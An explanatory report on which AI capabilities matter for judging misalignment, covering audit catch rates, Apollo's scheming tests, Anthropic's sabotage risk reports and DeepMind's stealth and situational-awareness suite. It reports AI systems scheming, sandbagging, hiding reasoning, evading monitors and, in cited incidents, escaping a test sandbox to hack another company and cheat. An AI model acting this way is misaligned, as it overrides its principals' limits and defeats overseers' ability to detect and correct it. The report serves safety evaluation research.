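# Measuring the AI capabilities that matter most for judging misalignment

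## Why judging misalignment requires measuring capabilities

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned if it pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend and would reject. AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators test models for misalignment, mostly by putting a model (the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot) in a staged situation and counting how often it misbehaves. These counts are hard to interpret alone, because a model with unwanted aims may notice the test and behave as well as a model without them. How strongly good behavior in a test counts as evidence of alignment therefore depends on what the model can do, so assessments of misalignment include tests of ability.

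### The basic terms

Misalignment covers a wide range of conduct. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, starts with ordinary errors, such as a chatbot advising someone to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic. It then moves to models that exploit a loophole or conceal information because doing so serves their goals. The extreme would be a model with a lasting aim incompatible with human control, which the primer says no study has demonstrated in a released model. The hardest case to assess is scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues an aim at odds with its developer's.

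A capability is what a model can do when it tries, and a propensity is how often it behaves in a given way when it is free to choose. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, usually declined requests for discriminatory text, but crafted prompts that got round its safeguards showed that it could write such text. In the terms of *thinking about propensity evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, GPT-3.5 had the capability and a propensity not to use it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. On that definition, a capability test cannot detect misalignment and can only help an assessor interpret the tests that might.

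Most capability tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. A benchmark score is misleading if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below its ability, for instance to avoid restrictions. People who assess propensity often read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, because it may reveal a motive that the final answer leaves out. A developer can combine evidence about capability and propensity in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

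### How ability limits harm

The first reason to measure a model's capabilities is that they limit how much damage it could do if it were misaligned. CSIS points out in the second part of its primer that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, as when it obediently helps a malicious user, and that a model that breaks a rule in a clumsy attempt to be helpful can be misaligned but pose no danger. A model is both when it autonomously carries out much of a harmful task in pursuit of a goal its operators did not intend. CSIS's example is an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models undergoing a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test.

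The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by the independent evaluator METR, examined the AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps operating by itself without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. The reassuring part of this finding depends on the agents' lack of ability, and METR expected it to weaken substantially within months.

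A better-behaved model can still be riskier if it is more capable. Even if it errs less often, the expected harm may rise because it can do far more when it errs. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as its most capable model to that date. In a passage reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, the company judged it the best-aligned model it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure, but thought it likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released.

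Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, put this relation into a formula. They scored 13 models on 29 tasks, grouped the results into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, and multiplied the three, so a score near zero on any one factor pulls the product towards zero. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only when a model completed a harmful objective and an automated monitor missed it. Across models, the product correlated with the average failure rate at 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The correlation fell to 0.57 when they compared individual models on individual scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely.

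The study is good evidence that capability alone does not predict such failures. It is weaker evidence for the formula, since the researchers built the scenarios from the same three factors that make up the score. Their evasion factor also combines an ability, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running), with sabotage, which is closer to conduct.

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the usual rule in its textbook, which is that capability evaluations supply upper bounds on risk and propensity evaluations show which default behaviours might be a problem. The upper bound holds only if the testers brought out the model's best performance, so it will be too low if the model sandbags. A propensity score taken alone can overstate risk, because it may count attempts that would fail. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the developers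 of a model called Beam had an automated auditor tempt models to weaken the controls over them in 16 scenarios. The developers reported the share of runs that a grading model scored at 7 or more out of 10. They call this a measure of propensity, and write that real harm would also require the ability to succeed against real controls, a real deployment offering the same opportunity, and behaviour that persists where the model does not suspect an artificial scenario.

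### What a clean record is worth

Capability scores also bear on how far an assessor should trust good behaviour. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the dependence exact. Let p be the prior, the probability of serious misalignment before the audit, and let c be the catch rate, the share of misaligned models that the audit would expose. Suppose for simplicity that aligned models always pass. Then the probability that a model is misaligned although it passed is

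p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)].

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are seriously misaligned, a prior of 10%. An audit that catches 90% of the misaligned models passes the other 10, along with all 900 aligned models, so about 1.1% of the 910 models that pass are misaligned. An audit that catches 30% passes 70 misaligned models, so about 7.2% of the 970 models that pass are misaligned.

| Catch rate of the audit | Chance of misalignment after a clean result (10% prior) |
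|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

The same clean record thus leaves six to seven times as much risk in one case as in the other. This ratio barely depends on the prior. With a prior of 1% instead of 10%, the two audits leave risks of about 0.1% and 0.7%. Real audits sometimes fail an aligned model, but that doesn't matter much either. If a fifth of the aligned models failed by mistake, the risks with a 10% prior would be 1.4% and 8.9%.

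Repeating a weak audit helps only if the audits are independent, and they may not be. Three independent audits, each with a catch rate of 30%, would lower the 7.2% to 3.7%. But if a misaligned model passes the first audit because it can recognise tests of this kind, it will probably recognise the second and third as well, and the figure will stay close to 7.2%.

An assessor cannot estimate the catch rate from past results, because a misaligned model that passed looks just like an aligned one. Capability scores help with the estimate. A model that cannot tell a test from real use, or cannot plan without writing the plan down, has fewer ways to pass while misaligned, so the assessor can assume a higher catch rate. Anthropic made a similar argument in its April 2026 risk assessment of Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that has examined the argument, uses Anthropic's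 term for the catch rate, the "reliability of the assessment".

In one study, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for sabotage of safety research by three Anthropic models, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, and found none. It warned that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this. In later tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, UK AISI again saw no spontaneous attempts at sabotage. This time it also measured whether models could tell the test scenarios from deployment data, and every model it tested could do so reliably when prompted. This does not show that any of them did so unprompted, let alone that they behaved better because of it. But it removes one reason to expect the tests to catch most sabotage, namely that the models could not tell the tests from deployment.

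Comparisons between generations of models have the same problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at UK AISI in July 2026, reports that newer Anthropic models took fewer unsanctioned actions in its tests than older ones. Some models also showed high evaluation awareness, meaning they recognised that they were in a test of alignment. The investigators could not tell whether the decline came from better alignment or from more evaluation awareness.

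*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this worry. In its toy model, true alignment falls from 90.0% to 47.8% as the system grows. If the chance of detecting a failure also falls slowly with size, the alignment that auditors observe stays roughly flat. Auditors who know the detection rate can correct for it by scaling up the number of failures they found. Without that rate, the raw audit gives them only an upper limit on true alignment. The toy model shows that level audit results don't rule out a steep decline in alignment if nobody has tracked the relevant abilities, though it isn't evidence that real systems behave this way.

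### Why ability and inclination need separate tests

Both uses of a capability score assume that the score reflects ability alone. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published a suite of tests whose results showed how difficult it is to measure ability alone.

Meinke explained the design in a talk on the work, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. To scheme, a model needs a goal it can pursue coherently. It also needs enough situational awareness to understand that its developers did not intend this goal and would stop it from pursuing it openly. Finally, it has to conclude from these facts that it should undermine its developers. A model that met all three conditions would be hard to catch, so Apollo supplied the first two in the text given to the model (hence "in-context") and watched for the third. In one test, Apollo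 instructed the model to favour public transport over general traffic. While reading files for a planning task, the model found a note in which its developers said they wanted the reverse and would shut down a model that disobeyed. Apollo recorded whether the model then acted against the developers' oversight. Apollo also tested for what Meinke called deferred subversion, in which a model behaves as expected for the wrong reasons, as when it sandbags.

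Apollo intended the suite to measure capability. Its researchers reasoned that a strongly worded goal would override a model's own inclinations, so the suite would measure only the model's ability to recognize scheming as a useful strategy.

In June 2025 Apollo Research ran its scheming tests on newer models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) compares three settings. Under the "Strong Goal Nudge", the model was told to achieve its goal and that nothing else mattered. Under "No Nudge", it was told only the goal. The "No Goal" setting, used for a single sandbagging test, stated no goal. More capable models schemed more often on average, with and without the nudge, and their plans were more proactive and rigorous. But the results varied widely between tasks, and in several cases a more capable model had a significantly lower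 rate on one task and a significantly higher rate on another.

Apollo did not treat the average as proof that scheming ability grows with general ability. Its researchers wrote that the suite measures capabilities and propensities "in a way that is hard to disentangle". They could not be confident that a model scoring 0.7 with the strong nudge was more capable of scheming than one scoring 0.3, since a difference in propensity could explain the entire gap.

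The observed scheming rate can be treated as the chance that a model identifies the scheming strategy, multiplied by the chance that it then uses it. A rate of 0.3 could therefore come from a model that always identifies the strategy and uses it 30% of the time, or from one that identifies it 30% of the time and then always uses it. The second model is likely to scheme much more often as its capabilities improve. The rate does set a minimum for both probabilities, because neither can be smaller than their product, so Apollo treats any rate above zero as proof that a model is capable of basic scheming reasoning.

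Apollo regards only the No Goal setting as a clean measurement of propensity, since any aim the model pursues there must come from its training. The released version of Claude Opus 4 schemed about half as often as an early version when the instructions contained no nudge, and about equally often with the strong nudge. The two versions probably differed little in ability, so the later training most likely changed what the model was inclined to do with weak prompting, but not what it could do when strongly nudged. Apollo had advised Anthropic against deploying the early version because of its high rates of deception, while judging it "not sufficiently capable of causing catastrophic harms" when it schemed. That advice required estimates of both ability and inclination, which the suite could not measure separately.

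Lower capability can also make a model look more misaligned than it is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can make a model less able to recall a fact or resist a misleading user, which raises its measured misalignment even though its disposition has not changed. The paper therefore flags any model whose capability score has dropped more than five percentage points below the original model's. It also pairs each model trained to induce misalignment with a control that differs only in the content of its training examples. The researchers had to measure capability separately to find that capability loss explained only a small part of the changes in these experiments.

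Sources differ on whether to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. *PropensityBench* criticises safety testing for asking mainly what a model can do and neglecting what it would do if it had dangerous capabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised in BCLP's *the eus general purpose ai code of practice key takeaways*, lists capabilities such as evading human oversight and propensities such as misalignment as separate sources of risk. Apollo wrote in 2025 that it was moving away from trying to separate the two in tests of scheming, though it still saw value in the distinction for other subjects, such as a model's ability to do AI research. That is reasonable for a single test of scheming, but it makes the assessor more dependent on capability scores from other tests, preferably on tasks where the model has no evident reason to hold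 back.

There are too many such tasks to run all of them on every new model. Evaluators need to choose a few abilities to measure in the same way across many models, picking those that help most in judging how much harm a misaligned model could cause and how likely an audit would have been to catch the misalignment.

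## Which abilities misalignment assessments rely on

One way to choose abilities for a benchmark suite is to look at which ones assessors already rely on. An online proposal, *more detailed proposal for measuring alignment of current*, suggested finding out which questions about a model's ability come up most often in judging misalignment, to inform a suite of benchmarks. AI companies and evaluators have since published enough assessments to attempt a rough count of these questions.

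In the count below, an ability counts for an organisation if one of its assessments uses the ability (or the lack of it) as a premise, or devotes a test to it. A passing mention does not count. If an organisation's document gives rules for assessing models but no verdict on any particular model, an ability counts if the document lists it as something to assess. Anthropic's reports come first because they set out their premises in the most detail, and because those premises changed as the models improved.

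### Anthropic's reports from October 2025 to February 2026

Anthropic (2025) began the series with a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, presented it as practice for obligations the company might later face under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The subject was "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not negligible, and rested the judgement largely on three claims:

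- Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous action.
- On complex tasks it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when prompted to do so.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one interaction to the next.

Only the claim about goals concerns alignment. The other two concern ability, and much of the evidence for them came from ordinary mistakes. Opus 4 occasionally got two- and three-digit arithmetic wrong, called software functions that did not exist and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. Anthropic also ran three tests of concealment. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without being caught. The second test measured whether the model could deliberately do worse at machine learning research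 without a monitor noticing, and the third whether it could plan sabotage under patchy oversight. Anthropic took the results as evidence of weak deception skills, though it thought better prompting might raise the scores noticeably.

A model's limits in carrying out long plans and in hiding them reinforce each other, because a secret plan requires it to both complete and conceal every step. If a model has a 95% chance of doing both at each of 20 independent steps, it would get through the whole plan unnoticed only about 36% of the time. Anthropic made the same argument without numbers, saying that if Opus 4 tried sabotage this complex, it would fail visibly often enough for the company to notice the tendency.

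The argument is much weaker for harm that takes a single act. Anthropic acknowledged that its evidence was less reassuring about one-off actions than about extended plans. It felt least able to rule out a model leaking proprietary information to damage its developer, though it also considered this pathway the furthest from catastrophe.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* applied a revised argument to Claude Opus 4.6. The company had promised such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its policy would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". The report's argument still relied on assessments of this kind. By then, Anthropic described its model as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours.

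Anthropic now claimed that its training practices were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous coherent goals, and that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. Finally, it claimed that ambitious harm was very difficult for the model while the company's safeguards were in place, because the model was limited in its long-term planning and its opaque reasoning (reasoning that affects the output but does not appear in the chain of thought).

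In this version, limits on the model's abilities are a reason to trust both the assessment's evidence and the safeguards. The claim about hiding goals supports the evidence. Anthropic backed it with sections on reliability at complex tasks, evaluation awareness, sabotage tests and steganography (hiding a message in innocent-looking text). The claim about opaque reasoning and planning supports the safeguards, since a model with those limits would struggle to cause serious harm even if the assessment had missed its goals.

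Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide assessment from the same month, contains the same four claims under almost identical headings. The tally is therefore by organisation, because counting documents would count the same argument twice.

### Why only covertness and reliability still counted in April 2026

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reasoned that a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. It estimated the chance of an attempt from evidence about alignment, and the chance of success from evidence about monitoring and security. Tests of the model's ability to act covertly contributed to both estimates.

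Anthropic considered six pathways to harm. A model might hold back effort on safety research in general, or undermine particular projects. It might plant weaknesses in code that would help future misaligned models, or corrupt those models' training data. It might copy itself out of the company and operate independently, or keep running inside the company without permission. Because Mythos Preview had only a limited release, Anthropic set aside pathways that depended on outside use.

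Anthropic could argue that some of this work was too hard for earlier models, but it wrote that Mythos Preview might be able to do every task in the six pathways if given enough computing time, no monitoring, and the freedom to fail and try again. General limits on capability therefore gave little reassurance. The remaining reassurance was the possibility that the model could not do the tasks covertly, or could not do them without repeated attempts.

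A model that succeeds at a task one time in five will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time, so its unreliability offers little protection if nobody is monitoring it. If the first failure leads to detection, its chance of succeeding is only 20%. Monitoring therefore makes unreliability useful to the defender, but only if the model cannot evade the monitoring.

Anthropic accordingly concentrated on three abilities.

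**Opaque reasoning** is the ability to perform complex tasks without a chain of thought, or with one that does not mention the task. Strong opaque reasoning would make harmful work harder to detect. It would also support evaluation awareness by letting a misaligned model silently work out whether it was being tested. Anthropic claimed that if a topic is missing from Mythos Preview's chain of thought, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. It did not claim that the chain of thought was a complete account of the model's reasoning.

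Secret keeping is the ability to complete a task without mentioning it. Anthropic treats this as separate from the ability to do a task without reasoning about it in writing, because a model that doesn't need written reasoning may still mention the task. In Anthropic's example, a model receives a secret code and an instruction never to reveal it, even in its chain of thought. This requires almost no reasoning, but the model must control what it writes. Anthropic thought a consistently misaligned model without this control would probably give itself away during an alignment assessment.

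**Careful and decisive action.** Several pathways require a model to recognise good opportunities and leave bad ones alone, because a badly timed attempt could expose it. For some pathways, a model might act so rarely that an audit would probably miss it. Anthropic had no test designed specifically for this ability, so it adapted its hidden-task tests by telling Mythos Preview to attempt only tasks it was confident of completing unnoticed. It also tested whether the model could take a harmless action at a specified low rate. Anthropic concluded that the model could not reliably do either under realistic conditions.

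The tests do not match these abilities one to one. Anthropic's system card for the model, the technical document released with it, has separate entries for encoded reasoning, sandbagging, two hidden-task tests, selective attacks, very rare actions and keeping a password secret. The hidden-task tests probably draw on both opaque reasoning and secret keeping, and Anthropic did not try to separate the two, so a low score could come from weakness in either. A combined score may be enough for judging a single model, but it is awkward for a benchmark suite, because two models could get the same score for different reasons and improve at different rates.

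Anthropic was only moderately confident in its conclusions. None of its tests reproduced the tasks in the pathways, such as covertly undermining research. The tests also put the secret in the model's instructions, which may make it harder to hide than an aim the model acquired in training. If so, a low score would understate how well a model could hide aims of its own.

An audit can fail even when a model is poor at concealing its misalignment. In one exercise, Anthropic's auditors failed to detect the problem in a deliberately misaligned model, even though its makers had not trained it to avoid mentioning the behaviour in other settings. The model misbehaved only under conditions that the audit did not reproduce. Anthropic distinguishes such context-dependent misalignment from coherent misalignment, in which unwanted aims influence most of what a model does. Tests of covert ability are more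 informative about the chance of catching coherent misalignment, because a model that behaves well on most inputs has no misbehaviour to conceal during most of an audit.

### Covert capabilities in the August 2026 report

By August, Anthropic's argument began with these abilities. Its *Risk Report* (2026) of that month covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. The section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, and the first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* quotes the company's definition of these capabilities: "the ability for a model to intentionally undermine the various oversight mechanisms" that Anthropic uses to evaluate and limit the model's behaviour.

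The rest of the argument works like a set of accounts. Anthropic separates misalignment that arises naturally from misalignment that someone engineers. It then takes the natural kind, along eight pathways (the April list plus interference with other AI developers and with governments), and divides the expected harm into three terms:

R = R(known) + R(pervasive) + R(context-dependent).

R(known) is harm from misalignment the company has reason to think exists. R(pervasive) is harm from severe misalignment it does not know about that appears across a wide range of inputs. R(context-dependent) is harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only under narrow conditions. Each term is a product:

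probability of the misalignment × expected harm if it exists × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Most of the remaining claims assign values to parts of these products. Anthropic considers the expected harm from both known misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment low, and it considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It judges that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the known and context-dependent kinds, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it from the pervasive kind. The last two claims are that its threat analysis is sufficient and that the risk from engineered misalignment is low.

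Several of the other claims depend on the claim about covert capabilities, although it does not itself set the value of any single term. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic often argues that a form of misalignment is probably rare because the company has not seen it. This argument works only if models could not easily conceal that misalignment. The claim that safeguards would catch harmful actions relies on the same assumption. An error about covert capabilities would therefore affect more than one factor in the same product. For example, if strong covert capabilities made unknown pervasive misalignment three times as likely and also tripled the fraction of harm that safeguards fail to prevent, R(pervasive) would be nine times as large.

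Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a detailed commentary on the document, groups the evidence that covert capabilities are weak under four headings: opaque reasoning, keeping things out of the chain of thought, obfuscating actions, and acting selectively. These cover all the April abilities and add concealment in actions to concealment in writing. Mowshowitz thought the overall claim was probably true for now, but was sceptical of this evidence because it came from evaluations, which a covert model might recognise. Anthropic lists first among its limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. According to Mowshowitz, it also acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about weak covert capabilities were false.

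Mowshowitz also objected that misbehaviour can go unnoticed, even when a model lacks covert abilities, if nobody looks at the right records. In an Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. Weak covert abilities make misbehaviour more likely to be caught only to the extent that monitoring covers the places where it occurs, and no benchmark of the model can measure that coverage.

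Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" in the August report, and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's outside assessment of the argument, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

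### What other organisations look for

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) names two abilities in its approach to misalignment: situational awareness and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight). The company is concerned that a model with enough of both could undermine human control, and its researchers have built tests for each.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a wider list. Its areas for further research include long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards. It defines sandbagging and undermining safeguards in terms of both ability and propensity, so a test built on either definition would have the same difficulty as Apollo's scheming tests.

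UK AISI tested for evaluation awareness in its sabotage studies. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) also tracks self-replication and sandbagging because these abilities could help a model escape human control.

The conclusion about rogue deployments in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* depends largely on how well AI systems can operate for long periods without human help and how well they can withstand security measures and monitoring.

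The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Its list of capabilities to consider includes autonomous operation, long-horizon planning, evading human oversight and self-replication. It also includes "self-reasoning", a model's ability to reason about itself and its environment, including whether it is being evaluated. The code covers many risks besides misalignment, so the tally's entries from it are weaker evidence that assessors depend on an ability than a premise about that ability in one of Anthropic's arguments.

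| Ability | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | UK AISI | METR | EU code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evading oversight, as one broad ability | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | 5 |
| Situational awareness, including evaluation awareness | yes | yes | – | yes | – | yes | 4 |
| Long autonomous work | yes | – | yes | – | yes | yes | 4 |
| Sandbagging | yes | – | yes | yes | – | – | 3 |
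| Self-replication | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes | 3 |
| Opaque reasoning | yes | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Secret keeping | yes | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Choosing when to act | yes | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |

The table treats the EU code as an organisation. A dash means that the named documents do not give the ability a separate role, though the organisation may well have studied it elsewhere.

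### How to read the tally

Evading oversight has the highest total, but it is too broad to serve as a benchmark. A model might evade oversight by reasoning silently, keeping a secret, waiting for the right moment, or some combination of these. Of the six organisations, only Anthropic makes each of these abilities a separate part of its argument, so their totals of 1 mostly reflect how finely each organisation divides the subject. Someone who built a benchmark suite from the rows with the highest totals would choose "evading oversight" and then have to break it down again to find anything measurable.

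Counting documents instead of organisations would have put opaque reasoning level with situational awareness, because opaque reasoning appears in four Anthropic reports (two from February, one from April and one from August), while four separate organisations name situational awareness. If Anthropic is left out, evading oversight still leads with four of the remaining five organisations, followed by situational awareness, long autonomous work and self-replication with three each. Support for the broad abilities therefore does not depend on Anthropic, although the finer division of covert ability does.

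Even the organisations are not fully independent of one another. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report before publishing its own assessment, and people in this small field read one another's work, so a list of pathways or a convenient test can spread without anyone showing that it is the best choice. Anthropic has kept much the same list of pathways since its pilot report.

How many assessments cover an ability also depends on how easy it is to measure. SHADE-Arena already existed when Anthropic needed a test of concealment, and the company has used it in assessments since 2025. In April 2026, there was no test designed specifically to measure the ability to choose when to act, although Anthropic considered that ability necessary for several pathways. Assessors have little to report about such an ability, so it will appear in few assessments however much it matters.

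Some abilities disappear from the premises of these assessments as models acquire them. In October 2025 Anthropic could cite Opus 4's trouble with tasks longer than tens of minutes as reassurance. By April 2026 it described Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, and its argument no longer relied much on general weakness at long tasks. Long autonomous work still matters to the risk, if anything more than before, because a model that can work for days can do more damage. Counting premises therefore favours abilities that models still lack, so a suite meant to last through several generations of models also has to track the ones they have gained.

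For these reasons, the tally is more useful as a list of candidates than as a ranking. An ability that several organisations independently name belongs on the list, but being named by only one is a poor reason to leave an ability off, especially when a published argument explains why a conclusion would fail without it.

### What existing benchmarks cover

Widely used benchmarks are little help in measuring most of these candidates. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared popular benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities listed in the EU code. They had a language model decide which of the listed items, if any, each of 194,955 benchmark questions addressed. The largest group of relevant questions concerned models' tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact.

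The judge matched 851 questions (about 0.4%) to long-horizon planning and 11 (roughly one in 18,000) to self-reasoning. It matched none to evading human oversight, the ability with the highest total in the table.

An automated judge makes mistakes, and with only 11 questions on self-reasoning, a handful of errors would change that figure considerably, though not the general picture. The format of the benchmarks explains part of the gap. Most consist of standalone questions with short answers, whereas a model evades oversight through a series of actions in an environment where someone is watching. Adding more questions of the usual type would not fill that gap. The study examined general benchmarks, so its zero for evading oversight does not mean that nobody tests the ability. SHADE-Arena does, but it was built for safety research, and such tests are much less likely to have scores for a wide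 range of models.

Benchmarks for AI agents come closer to what assessors need because they involve actions in an environment. But in a 2026 taxonomy of 40 agent safety benchmarks, misalignment was the primary subject of only four. Others may touch on it while focusing on another subject, such as misuse by a malicious user, so four is a low estimate of the relevant work. Even a benchmark about misalignment may measure only how often a model misbehaves, without showing whether a model that behaved well could have hidden its aims. For the covert abilities in particular, evaluators have had to build their own tests, starting from an argument about which abilities a model would need to cause harm unnoticed.

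## A test suite derived from a safety argument

Google DeepMind researchers asked what abilities a misaligned model would need to cause severe harm by scheming, and then wrote tests for those abilities. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) presents the safety argument and the tests. Google has since run the tests on newer models, and an outside team has reviewed the argument in detail, so the suite is a good example of what this way of choosing abilities can do.

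### The inability argument

DeepMind's argument is a safety case based on inability. It is meant to show that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims, which spares the developer from having to prove that the model is aligned. It has three steps:

1. Scheming that causes severe harm requires both situational awareness and stealth.
2. A model that fails good tests of either ability very likely lacks that ability, and so cannot scheme successfully.
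3. The risk of severe harm from scheming by such a model is therefore low, even if the model is misaligned.

The claim that a model would need both situational awareness and stealth rests on the assumption that companies' existing checks work about as well on AI systems as on employees. DeepMind's researchers considered three kinds of harm: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. They thought basic situational awareness would be enough for these, since a model only has to understand its deployment well enough to pick a strategy that works there. They set the threshold for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. Companies already review code and monitor security, which usually stops employees from doing serious damage. Under that assumption, only a model as stealthy as the best humans could get past these checks. A company with weaker checks would also have to worry about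 less stealthy models.

Inferring from failed tests that a model lacks an ability assumes that the tests are good proxies. The researchers could not let a model attempt real catastrophic sabotage, so they used smaller tasks that require the same abilities. A failure is informative only if a model capable of catastrophic sabotage would have passed the smaller task, and only if the tested model was trying.

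The conclusion about risk assumes that the deployed model is no more capable than the tested one. This assumption could fail if the company gives the model better tools, or if it deploys a stronger successor before repeating the tests.

Because a schemer needs both abilities, the developer only has to show that one is missing. The argument can survive a mistake about awareness if the finding on stealth is sound, and the reverse. It cannot survive a mistake about what scheming requires. In terms of probabilities, after the test results are in,

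P(model can cause severe harm by scheming) ≤ P(it has both abilities) + P(such harm does not require both).

Suppose the tests leave a 2% chance that the model has both abilities, and there is a 10% chance that severe harm does not require both. The upper limit on the probability of severe harm is then 12%. Perfect tests would lower it only to 10%, because test results do not change the chance that severe harm does not require both abilities.

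### What the tests measure

The suite has five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) names the stealth tests as cover your tracks, decision sabotage, strategic rule breaking, oversight pattern and classifier evasion. It counts only seven awareness tests, but DeepMind's reports use eleven. DeepMind has released the suite publicly, so other evaluators can run it.

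In a stealth test, the model has to achieve an illicit objective without raising suspicion. In "Cover your tracks", it works as a personal assistant and has to make the user miss an important meeting without leaving evidence. The models of 2025 completed one of the task's four steps, sometimes a second, and almost never the other two, while people always completed three and often all four. In "Strategic Rule Breaking", the model answers customer support tickets under a set of rules, with occasional checks and penalties for violations. Its score depends on how well it understands the checks.

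DeepMind set the pass mark by having people attempt the same tasks. A model passes a stealth test if it does better than the top half of the participants. Comparing models with people is more useful for a safety argument than ranking them against each other, because the top-ranked model may still be poor at the task. The pass mark is also lower than the danger level in the safety argument, since beating the top half of the participants is easier than matching the most skilled humans. This makes the test cautious, because a model that fails it is unlikely to reach the danger level.

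The awareness tests give the model an ordinary task that it cannot complete under its current settings. In "Max Tokens", the settings limit how much text the model can produce at a time, and the task requires more. The model succeeds only if it notices the limit and changes its own configuration.

The model is instructed to pursue the objective, so an unwillingness to scheme should not lower its score. Other researchers have measured the inclination to scheme separately. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios. This figure cannot be compared with a score on DeepMind's suite.

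The separation works better for stealth than for awareness. In the awareness tests, the model is told to finish the task but isn't told to change its settings, so it might notice the limit and leave it alone because nobody gave it permission to change it. DeepMind's researchers attributed many failures to models not noticing their limitations or not attempting the necessary changes, and suggested that the models lacked either awareness or the curiosity to explore their surroundings. Curiosity is closer to a propensity than to a capability. A cautious model and an oblivious one would both fail, but only the oblivious one lacks the ability that the safety argument is about. Recording both whether the model noticed the limit and whether it removed it would help to tell them apart. Question-based tests avoid the problem by asking models directly about their situation.

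### Scores from May 2025 to February 2026

| Date | Model | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Best models from several developers | 2 of 5 | 2 of 11 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 of 4 | 3 of 11 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | similar to Gemini 3 Pro | almost 100% success on three tests that no model had consistently solved; inconsistent on others |

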